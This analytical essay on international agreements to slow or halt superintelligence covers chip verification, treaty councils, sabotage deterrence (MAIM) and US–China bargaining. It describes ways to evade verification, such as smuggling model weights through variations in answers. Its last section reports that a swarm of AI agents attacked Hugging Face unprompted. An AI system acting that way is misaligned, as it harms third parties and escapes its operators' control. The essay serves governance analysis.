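Fear of spying has limited arms control before. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification. Exempting military data centers from an AI treaty would be a similar compromise and would leave the same gap as the IAIO's civilian-only scheme.

Cankaya tries to reduce the risk by keeping all the original data at the site and releasing only hashes and verdicts. A dishonest inspector could still extract a little information by rigging their computer to malfunction at chosen moments. Each fault could reveal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Human inspectors might also remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could eventually replace them, because the operator could wipe an AI's memory afterwards. Both governments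 would first have to trust the AI.

Any complex chip is hard to trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

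The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own processors, and optical splitters give it a copy of what the other's devices send. A splitter is essentially two glass fibres fused together, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side supplies half of the random input, and neither can control the outcome.

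Even so, an operator could hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Rerunning the answers exactly would remove most of this opportunity. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it does not directly prevent the work itself. A developer who used a secretly trained model inside the same data center might not need to send it out.

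A cheater could also blame suspicious results on malfunctions. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Cheating would be easy if inspectors accepted every failure as innocent, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated them all as violations. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps for investigating a suspicious result, with each step revealing more than the last.

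The system relies partly on deterrence. Cankaya assumes that a government will not cheat if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds its expected gain. For most treaties, a 95% chance of detection would be enough. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might still cheat.

### Telling training from inference

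Several of the treaty drafts restrict training but let people keep using existing models, so inspectors have to tell training from use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could do this from power readings if a state disguised its work. Temporary access to the code would make the readings more useful, because inspectors could learn what each kind of job looks like on that hardware.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text a model produces, but not the updates that groups of chips must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking the cables, without seeing any code.

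The limit would have to be tight. Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a large inference site. At about 17 bits per token, 128 chips would need to send only about 4.4 megabits a second. An update for a model with 100 billion weights might take up 200 gigabytes, which would take more than four days to send at that rate. But commercial services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. If the limit allowed for this, the same update could be sent in just over an hour. Developers are also learning to train models with fewer exchanges, so officials would have to keep tightening the limit.

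Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear, because a model's attempts at a task are inference and only adjusting its weights is training. Chips producing the attempts could look much like chips running a chatbot. Recomputation would help, because inspectors could check whether all the sampled answers came from the same unchanged weights. They would still need to know whether someone was using those answers to train another model elsewhere.

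Cankaya therefore thinks that measuring the shares of training and inference is insufficient, and wants evidence detailed enough to identify every job. Inspectors could then recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate methods that did not yet exist. The operator would have to keep those records, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement required.

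## Deciding, enforcing and ending an agreement

When inspectors find unexplained chips or a false record, somebody has to decide whether this is a breach and how to respond. The two treaty drafts by MIRI researchers give this job to very different bodies.

### Fifteen governments or two

The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It would have three parts:

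- a Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, to set policy, adopt the budget and elect ten members of the council;
- an Executive Council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate among the world's regions;
- a Technical Secretariat under a director-general, to track chips, review training runs and define forbidden research.

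No council member would have a veto. If all 15 voted, eight could order an inspection, so the ten elected members could outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France together.

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The two decide by consensus, and either can veto the technical body's actions. The council may add members later. Until then, other countries can send it recommendations and, if invited, join its discussions, but they cannot vote. The technical body must share everything it learns with both governments so that each can reach its own conclusions.

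The argument for a council of only the two leading AI powers is that no AI agreement can work without them, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer governments have to approve each change. But when the two disagree, the council can do nothing, whereas a council of 15 can outvote an obstructive member. The larger council also has a better claim to legitimacy, since other countries that share the risk would have some say. However, the two powers would have to let other governments order inspections of their data centers.

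Neither council has an obvious place for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but does not belong to the UN. The drafters would copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Changing the limits

Suppose a more efficient training method has made the compute limit too high. Under both drafts, the director-general could lower it immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

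The council of 15 would seek consensus for 24 hours and then take a majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough. In the two-member council, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. Neither draft settles whether the director-general could issue the same order again on day 31.

The rules for loosening a limit matter just as much. On the council of 15, a simple majority could raise the limit for everyone, but exempting a single medical model would take two-thirds. It would be safer if a few members could tighten a limit but loosening it took many. Apart from the director-general's emergency power, neither draft makes tightening easier than loosening.

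Amending the treaty itself is much harder under the website's draft. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and any one state can then defeat it. If the council recommends the change, states that stay silent for 90 days count as agreeing. Under the later agreement, the United States and China could amend the text for every member. This is quick, but other governments would have to sign a treaty that two countries can rewrite without them.

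### One suspected breach

Suppose American satellite images suggest that another member state is hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents in a warehouse. The two drafts prescribe nearly the same steps.

American officials would first notify the country, the director-general and the council. The country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It could use all five days and then give an evasive answer. The Americans could avoid this delay by requesting a challenge inspection at once.

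The council would then have to approve the inspection, with no deadline for deciding. To block it, the accused country would need enough support to prevent a majority on the council of 15, but only China's support on the two-member council. After approval, the country would have 24 hours to open the warehouse, but it could reject one proposed inspector after another unless it had already accepted a list of them.

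After the inspection, the council would decide whether the country had broken the agreement. If so, it could demand more monitoring, order the country to give up its chips, or call for sanctions. This decision has no deadline either, and on the two-member council China could again prevent it.

Sanctions might include freezing assets, refusing visas and stopping chip exports. Each government would have to apply them itself, and some might not. Members could also appeal to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. None of these measures would switch off chips the violator already had, and it might keep using them, as North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

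As a last resort, both drafts allow "Protective Actions", which are cyberattacks, seizure of chips, or military strikes on data centers. Any member with credible evidence could take them without a vote, though it should try milder measures first except in an emergency. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but on the two-member council, the United States could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

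The most dangerous step is therefore the only one that no other member can formally block. The drafters included it openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement. They base this step on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to armed attacks, and lawyers dispute how far it lets a state strike first. The threat is also much less credible against a nuclear power than against a small country.

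It could even discourage states from declaring their chips. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The drafters see it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable, but a government asked to concentrate its own chips may see it as a risk.

#### The process against the clock

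If nobody stalled and each council decision took a day, inspectors would enter the warehouse after about seven days, and the council would reach a finding on day eight. Going straight to an inspection would cut this to about three days. The table shows what a violator could train in the meantime, assuming its chips run at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
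|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days |

The hidden warehouse could finish a banned run before inspectors arrived, but it would need years to match the largest run that Epoch AI had estimated. Even a slow council might act in time to prevent a run of that size. The process would be far less useful against a country that expelled its inspectors and seized a million chips at its declared sites, because sanctions would barely have begun by the time it finished training.

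Nobody knows how long it would take to get from such a model to superintelligence, and better algorithms would shorten all the times in the table. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A breakout might then take a decade or more, but they decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

A quicker response would have to be ready beforehand. The options the drafters mention include switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centers, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. With licences, a deadlocked council would no longer protect the violator, because the chips would stop unless everyone agreed to keep them running. The drafters left both ideas out of their texts. Current chips could not resist a determined government, and each country would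 fear that its rival might use the switch during an unrelated crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without any formal agreement. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this scheme, a state would not seek dominance through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this may happen by default, citing precedents such as the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War.

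The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model in which a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, V* is 910 when π is 10% and 102 when π is 50%. Both sides are safer waiting when retaliation is likely.

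According to the same model, waiting is not safe in the AI race because the winner could dominate everyone else and nobody would be able to strike back. Rivals would have to act before the project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and describe MAIM as preemption, in which sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it. They therefore reject Wildeford's objections, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that states might be unable to retaliate or to tell who had attacked them.

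#### Detection

Acting early requires knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might attack because it misread China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Either mistake could be disastrous. Each side might also strike first because it expected the other to.

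Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging states to talk, explain their intentions and accept inspections. This is a fair argument for MAIM over an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that MAIM is better than a treaty. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, a co-author of the later MIRI agreement, points out that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot make a precise threat until they can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to provide this information at first.

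#### Red lines

The clearest line MAIM's supporters offer is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because the step from there to superintelligence might be very short. The line is also easy to approach gradually. Some large technology companies say AI already writes a substantial share of their code, and the change from assistance to autonomy may not happen on any single day.

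Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified how it would respond. The comparison is limited because outsiders may not notice when an AI company stops needing its researchers, whereas a power grid failure is obvious.

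#### Escalation

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore a saved copy if a model is damaged. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. If small attacks do not stop a rival, the attacker has to give up or attack more violently.

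In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary on MAIM for the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or is attacked, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that sabotage could still slow that state, force it to spend heavily on defence and steer it towards less dangerous methods. That would be useful, but it would achieve less than preventing superintelligence.

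MAIM also requires projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protections that would alarm rivals. But the same protections keep thieves from stealing a model's weights. American security experts are moving in the opposite direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with responses such as sanctions.

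*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI systems more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience could calm two governments that mainly fear each other, but it would also make it harder to stop a project that was about to lose control of its AI.

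In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) suggests that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, with a penalty larger than what the violator gained. The promise would need no new institution, and Manheim hopes that a future superintelligence might use it as a guide to what its creators deserved. But a state with an obedient superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, and nobody can count on a disobedient one to care what governments had agreed.

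Abecassis would keep deterrence but apply it earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. The MIRI agreement does roughly this. Outsiders can see a data center much more easily than automated research, and an attack on the data center would come before there was a dangerous model to copy.

### Lifting the restrictions

Both drafts have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once:

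- safety researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in making AI follow human intentions;
- experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls existed against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously.

Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Such conditions are more specific than the "broad scientific consensus" that the 2025 public statement demanded, but nobody has defined how many years or experts would be enough. Researchers would also have to build the record needed to meet them without training anything more capable than the treaty allowed.

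The council would have to decide when the conditions were met. With two members, either could prolong the halt indefinitely, and the country behind in AI might have reason to. Under the website's draft, a single state could block an amendment to end the ban, but a council majority could keep raising the compute limit until little of the ban remained. Opponents could object that this changed the treaty's purpose and needed an amendment, but the draft names no court to settle the dispute.

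A worse reason governments might end the halt is that they suspect a secret project elsewhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders in this position might have to choose between trusting the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

#### Leaving early

A country could withdraw by giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

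A small country with a few data centers might comply. The United States would have to give up most of its AI industry to withdraw on these terms, and a government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. If it refused, the 12 months would not protect other countries, because a million chips could complete an enormous training run in the first two weeks. The drafters concede that withdrawal is difficult to prevent and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and later built nuclear weapons.

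### Whether the controls would help dictators

The agreement would give governments access to training data, lists of who owned large numbers of chips and a reason to keep track of scientists. The website's draft would have let officials monitor the "whereabouts" of former AI researchers. It cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a possible model for penalties. Under that act, people who revealed nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could face execution. Scher and colleagues toned down both passages but kept the interviews and other checks on researchers.

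Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company may build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If it obeyed them, it might never be possible to remove them from power. They add that many governments already carry out surveillance, control exports and restrict nuclear research. To limit new abuses, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

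The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is decades away, people would live under the new powers for a long time in return for protection from a distant danger. The agreement would also leave dictators with the AI they have now, so their police could go on using existing models to search messages and recognize faces.

The reply also works better for chips than for people. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so an honestly run chip register would reveal little about most citizens' lives. But a government could call almost any computer scientist a risk and claim that a treaty required surveillance of them. An official from the researcher's own country could attend interviews, which might prevent mistreatment by foreigners but could also frighten a researcher who wanted to report that country's government.

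Asylum would help whistleblowers who managed to leave. Within a country, much would depend on whether courts and journalists could challenge whoever used the new powers. The two-member council would do little to make up for weak courts, since the United States and China could each block it from acting against their own abuses. On the council of 15, a majority could at least condemn the mistreatment of a whistleblower as a violation, whichever country was responsible.

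## Getting rival states to sign

These rules matter only if the United States and China both sign the agreement and keep it. In 2015 Brundage complained that Bostrom had not explained why competitors would cooperate, and the treaty drafts still cover what happens after states join in much more detail than why they would join.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state that has signed is considering a secret project. If nobody detects the project, the state gains G. If somebody does, it loses L. With a chance p of detection, the expected value of cheating is

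(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is negative when p is greater than G ÷ (G + L). If G is 9 and L is 1, cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance of detection is above 90%. If L is also 9, anything above 50% is enough. The numbers are only an illustration, and no government could put a reliable figure on G. But the formula shows what negotiators have to work with: the odds of detection, the penalty and the size of the prize.

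A 95% chance of detection deters a state from cheating only if the gain from undetected cheating is less than 19 times the loss from being caught, and a decisive, permanent lead in AI might be worth far more than that. Once a state had such a lead, other states might be unable to punish it. Cheating therefore has to be detected before it produces that lead.

The length of the project therefore matters. If a secret project has a 10% chance of exposure each month, the chance that it is exposed before it finishes is 92% if it takes two years, 72% if it takes one year and 27% if it takes three months. With G at 9 and L at 1, only the two-year project would be a bad bet.

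Deterring a state that suspects its rival of cheating requires an even higher chance of detection. Suppose a state sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating undetected, in which case an honest state would lose 9. Keeping the agreement then carries an expected loss of 1.8. If a secret project of its own would prevent that loss, and G and L are both 9, the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 60%. Inspections are therefore useful for reassuring honest states as well as for catching dishonest ones.

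### What each side would gain by signing

A state will sign only if it expects to do better under the agreement than in the race. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to whoever builds it first and nothing to the runner-up, that the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China 30%, and that there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe costing each of them 100. Racing is then worth

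0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 100 = 36 to the United States, and

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 to China.

If the two could instead build it safely later and share the 100, both would gain from any division that gave the United States more than 36 and China more than 4. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how the room for a deal depends on whether leaders believe in the danger. If leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, racing would be worth about 68 to the United States and 29 to China, leaving only 3 to bargain over. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

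The example also shows why China would reject an agreement that simply froze the American lead. China would get 0 for second place, less than the 4 it could expect from racing.

### Going first

It is difficult for the leading country or company to slow down first and hope that others follow. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed, says companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

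A company can achieve very little alone. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days. A country can do better, but according to Scher and colleagues, the United States would lose its lead in about six months if it paused.

Lifland still wants the United States to act first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

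A pause of this kind would be a believable signal because the United States would be giving up much of its lead. China would find it hard to dismiss the loss of three months from a six-month lead as a gesture, though it would learn almost nothing about American intentions from a pause of two or three days. But the pause would also put the negotiators under time pressure. Arms control talks often last for years, and the United States would have used up its lead long before they ended. China could drag out the talks just to make that happen.

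Lifland accepts the drawbacks of international coordination because safety may take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that the right choices could make the risk very small without much coordination of this kind. A country could almost manage alone if a year or two of extra safety work were enough, but no country could if the work takes a decade.

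### Throttling and export controls

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", which means restricting something China needs. The obvious candidates are advanced chips and the machines that make them, though a government could also restrict ordinary trade.

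In the example above, suppose throttling would cut China's chance of winning from 30% to 10%. Racing would then be worth −12 to China, so China would be better off signing even if it got nothing. But racing would also become more attractive to the United States, rising in value from 36 to 52. The threat of throttling improves the terms the United States can ask for, but it creates no extra room for a deal, since the two values still add up to 40.

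A state that threatens a rival also has to promise to stop if the rival complies. China would gain nothing by slowing down if the United States intended to throttle it anyway.

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has this difficulty. It has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this step.
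2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked AI progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

The evaluators could eventually help with the third step, because a foreign government has little reason to believe a company's own account of its research. Chinese officials would still have to trust evaluators whom American companies had let in.

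Alongside these steps, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The argument for combining these restrictions with the other steps is that a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken. Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

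That is a good argument for using export controls to gain time, but a weaker one for using them as leverage, because a government can trade a control away only if it is willing to lift it. If the United States needs its lead to slow down safely, it can't also offer to give up that lead in exchange for a Chinese slowdown. It could offer something smaller, such as access to chips that stay in monitored data centers, which would help Chinese companies serve their customers without letting them train larger models in secret.

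#### Who has the leverage

The United States has already traded some of its leverage over China for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. That December it allowed sales of more powerful chips for a 25% share. China did not have to limit its AI development in return for either concession.

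How much China wants the chips is unclear. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) says that the Chinese authorities would reportedly restrict purchases of some of the approved chips and exclude them from domestic subsidy programmes. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China doesn't want them at all and that fear of disrupted trade is reshaping American policy. If so, each country can hurt the other by restricting trade.

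Chinese buyers would hardly have paid smugglers for several hundred thousand H100-equivalents they had no use for. Most likely, Chinese companies want foreign chips now, while their government wants the country to stop depending on them. In that case, the threat is real but will weaken as Chinese factories improve.

Threats also depend on consistent policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American technology controls in December 2026 as at a crossroads between dealmaking with China and strict enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. That path may suit American exporters, but it would give China less reason to fear the controls or to expect relief from them.

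### Offering a share

The opposite approach is to make the agreement worth more to the states that join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning states that refuse to join if needed. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract or pressure nearly everyone else. The benefits would also make the agreement easier to enforce, since a state caught cheating would lose them, which raises L.

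Offering states benefits for signing works best when the coalition can take those benefits back. For example, it can cut off remote access to a data center in an afternoon, but it can't recover a model's weights after handing them over.

Access to data centers might persuade Kenya or Chile to sign, but China has its own. It lacks an assurance that it won't be permanently behind. A plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 comes closer to offering that assurance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

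In the example above, this would be like offering China 30 or 40 of the 100 instead of nothing. The United States would still get more than the 36 it could expect from racing. But American leaders would have to believe both that the race was that dangerous and that China would honour the bargain for more than a decade. A president who doubted either would think the plan gave away the American lead for nothing.

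### What Chinese critics object to

Chinese responses to Amodei's essay show how some in China view a slowdown combined with export controls. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, collected the views of three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposal hostile and noted that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security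 and the future of civilization.

Qi (2026) reported in the newspaper article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who opposed a moratorium. The experts believed both groups wanted to contain China, and called for closer coordination between the major economies and for "open, inclusive governance".

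A party newspaper chose these experts, so their comments are partly a negotiating position, but their complaint is reasonable. If an agreement slowed both countries while the United States kept restricting China's access to chips, the agreement would offer China roughly the second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

Chinese officials also have a historical reason for caution. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the American side mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up to nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but an official who connects the two will want to know what happens to China after it signs.

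This evidence shows what China would refuse more clearly than what it would accept. It would probably want limits that applied equally to both countries, some relief from chip controls, and a say in whatever eventually replaced the halt. Inspections may be less of an obstacle than Americans assume. Chinese researchers helped write Shih and Song's study of verification, and the Tsinghua scholar Dong favours cryptographic proof.

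### A route in stages

The two governments could also start with something much smaller than a halt. An appendix to the MIRI agreement describes a route in six stages, which Scher and colleagues call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries begin tracking chips and research, publish a little of what they find and start work on verification methods.
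2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems are for, what they can do, what hardware they use, and where its data centers are and how large. It doesn't reveal weights or algorithms. Each side also gives notice before large training runs, and other countries begin making voluntary disclosures.
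3. The two governments negotiate the compute limits, chip controls and research restrictions, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence.

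This order avoids one of the faults of the Baruch Plan, which asked the Soviet Union to open its nuclear industry while the United States still had its bombs. Here both countries disclose similar things at about the same time, and neither gives up much until it has seen how the other behaves. A government would gain little from a false declaration in stage two and could lose the rest of the agreement. Inspectors could also compare a list of data centers from stage two with what they found in stage four.

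However, the first three stages do not limit training. If each took a year, and compute requirements kept falling threefold annually, a model that now needs 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by the time the agreement took effect. To restrict the same capabilities as it would today, the limit would have to be about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The appendix gives no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so governments could stop at the second stage and claim success.

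The early stages are at least politically plausible. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. The first two stages would fit within such cooperation, and the US and Chinese governments were already talking about AI in the autumn of 2026. Scher and colleagues add that a government could, without any negotiation, take the precaution of not building secret data centers. A rival that later discovered one would have good reason to suspect others.

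### The missing precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a substitute. The Washington Naval Treaty fits this finding. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies that gave up battleships could build as many cruisers as they liked. A country that gave up superintelligence would have nothing comparable to build instead.

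According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, only one multilateral approach to powerful military technologies has a strong precedent. The countries that have a technology keep it from spreading and accept norms about its use, as the nuclear powers did. For AI, this would mean that the United States and China went on developing advanced models but kept them from everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that this would be less effective for AI than for nuclear weapons. They conclude that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is most feasible, and recommend steps that would be useful for all three.

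Abecassis, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, compares it to a more hopeful precedent, the defensive military coalitions that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat. The best-known example is the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Scher and colleagues describe the race to superintelligence as one that every side would lose, and states give up a weapon more readily if it would destroy its owner.

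The comparison with the wartime allies holds only to the extent that states believe superintelligence threatens them. The allies had no doubt that Germany was dangerous, since it had attacked two of them and declared war on the third. Many officials still see superintelligence mainly as something their own country could use, and as long as they do, the historical finding applies to them in full. If they came to believe that nobody could control it, the history of defensive coalitions would become a better guide.

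### Building institutions before the politics exist

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, objects more broadly that no design, however good, can create the political conditions it needs. The naval powers raced for years at great expense before signing a treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht thinks AI governance is nearly impossible before a comparable change, for three reasons.

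The major powers have too little to gain from signing. The United States could regulate its AI companies through its own laws, and it controls much of the chip supply, so it needs little from other countries on AI. Verification would also require the United States and China to expose secrets that they increasingly guard. Smaller countries lack the leverage to push them to sign, and they don't have better expertise.

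Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's example is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for importing advanced chips. A government that understood the stakes would have fought over its tier, but India hardly protested at being placed in the second, and the European Union did little about its members being split between tiers.

Opinions also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became politically important, national leaders took over from the specialists, reopened settled compromises, and nearly stopped the law from passing. A treaty that took four years to negotiate could be disrupted in this way several times.

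Leicht expects agreements to come out of crises, at emergency summits where leaders want something narrow they can adopt quickly. The model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of China and Russia, though it did not last. Leicht therefore argues that experts should prepare short, modular proposals, keep them "in the drawer", and inform governments that might host or broker talks, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. Leicht warns that improvised settlements can go badly wrong, as the Treaty of Versailles did.

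The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone having asked them to. Altman and Musk soon expressed similar views. But Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI.

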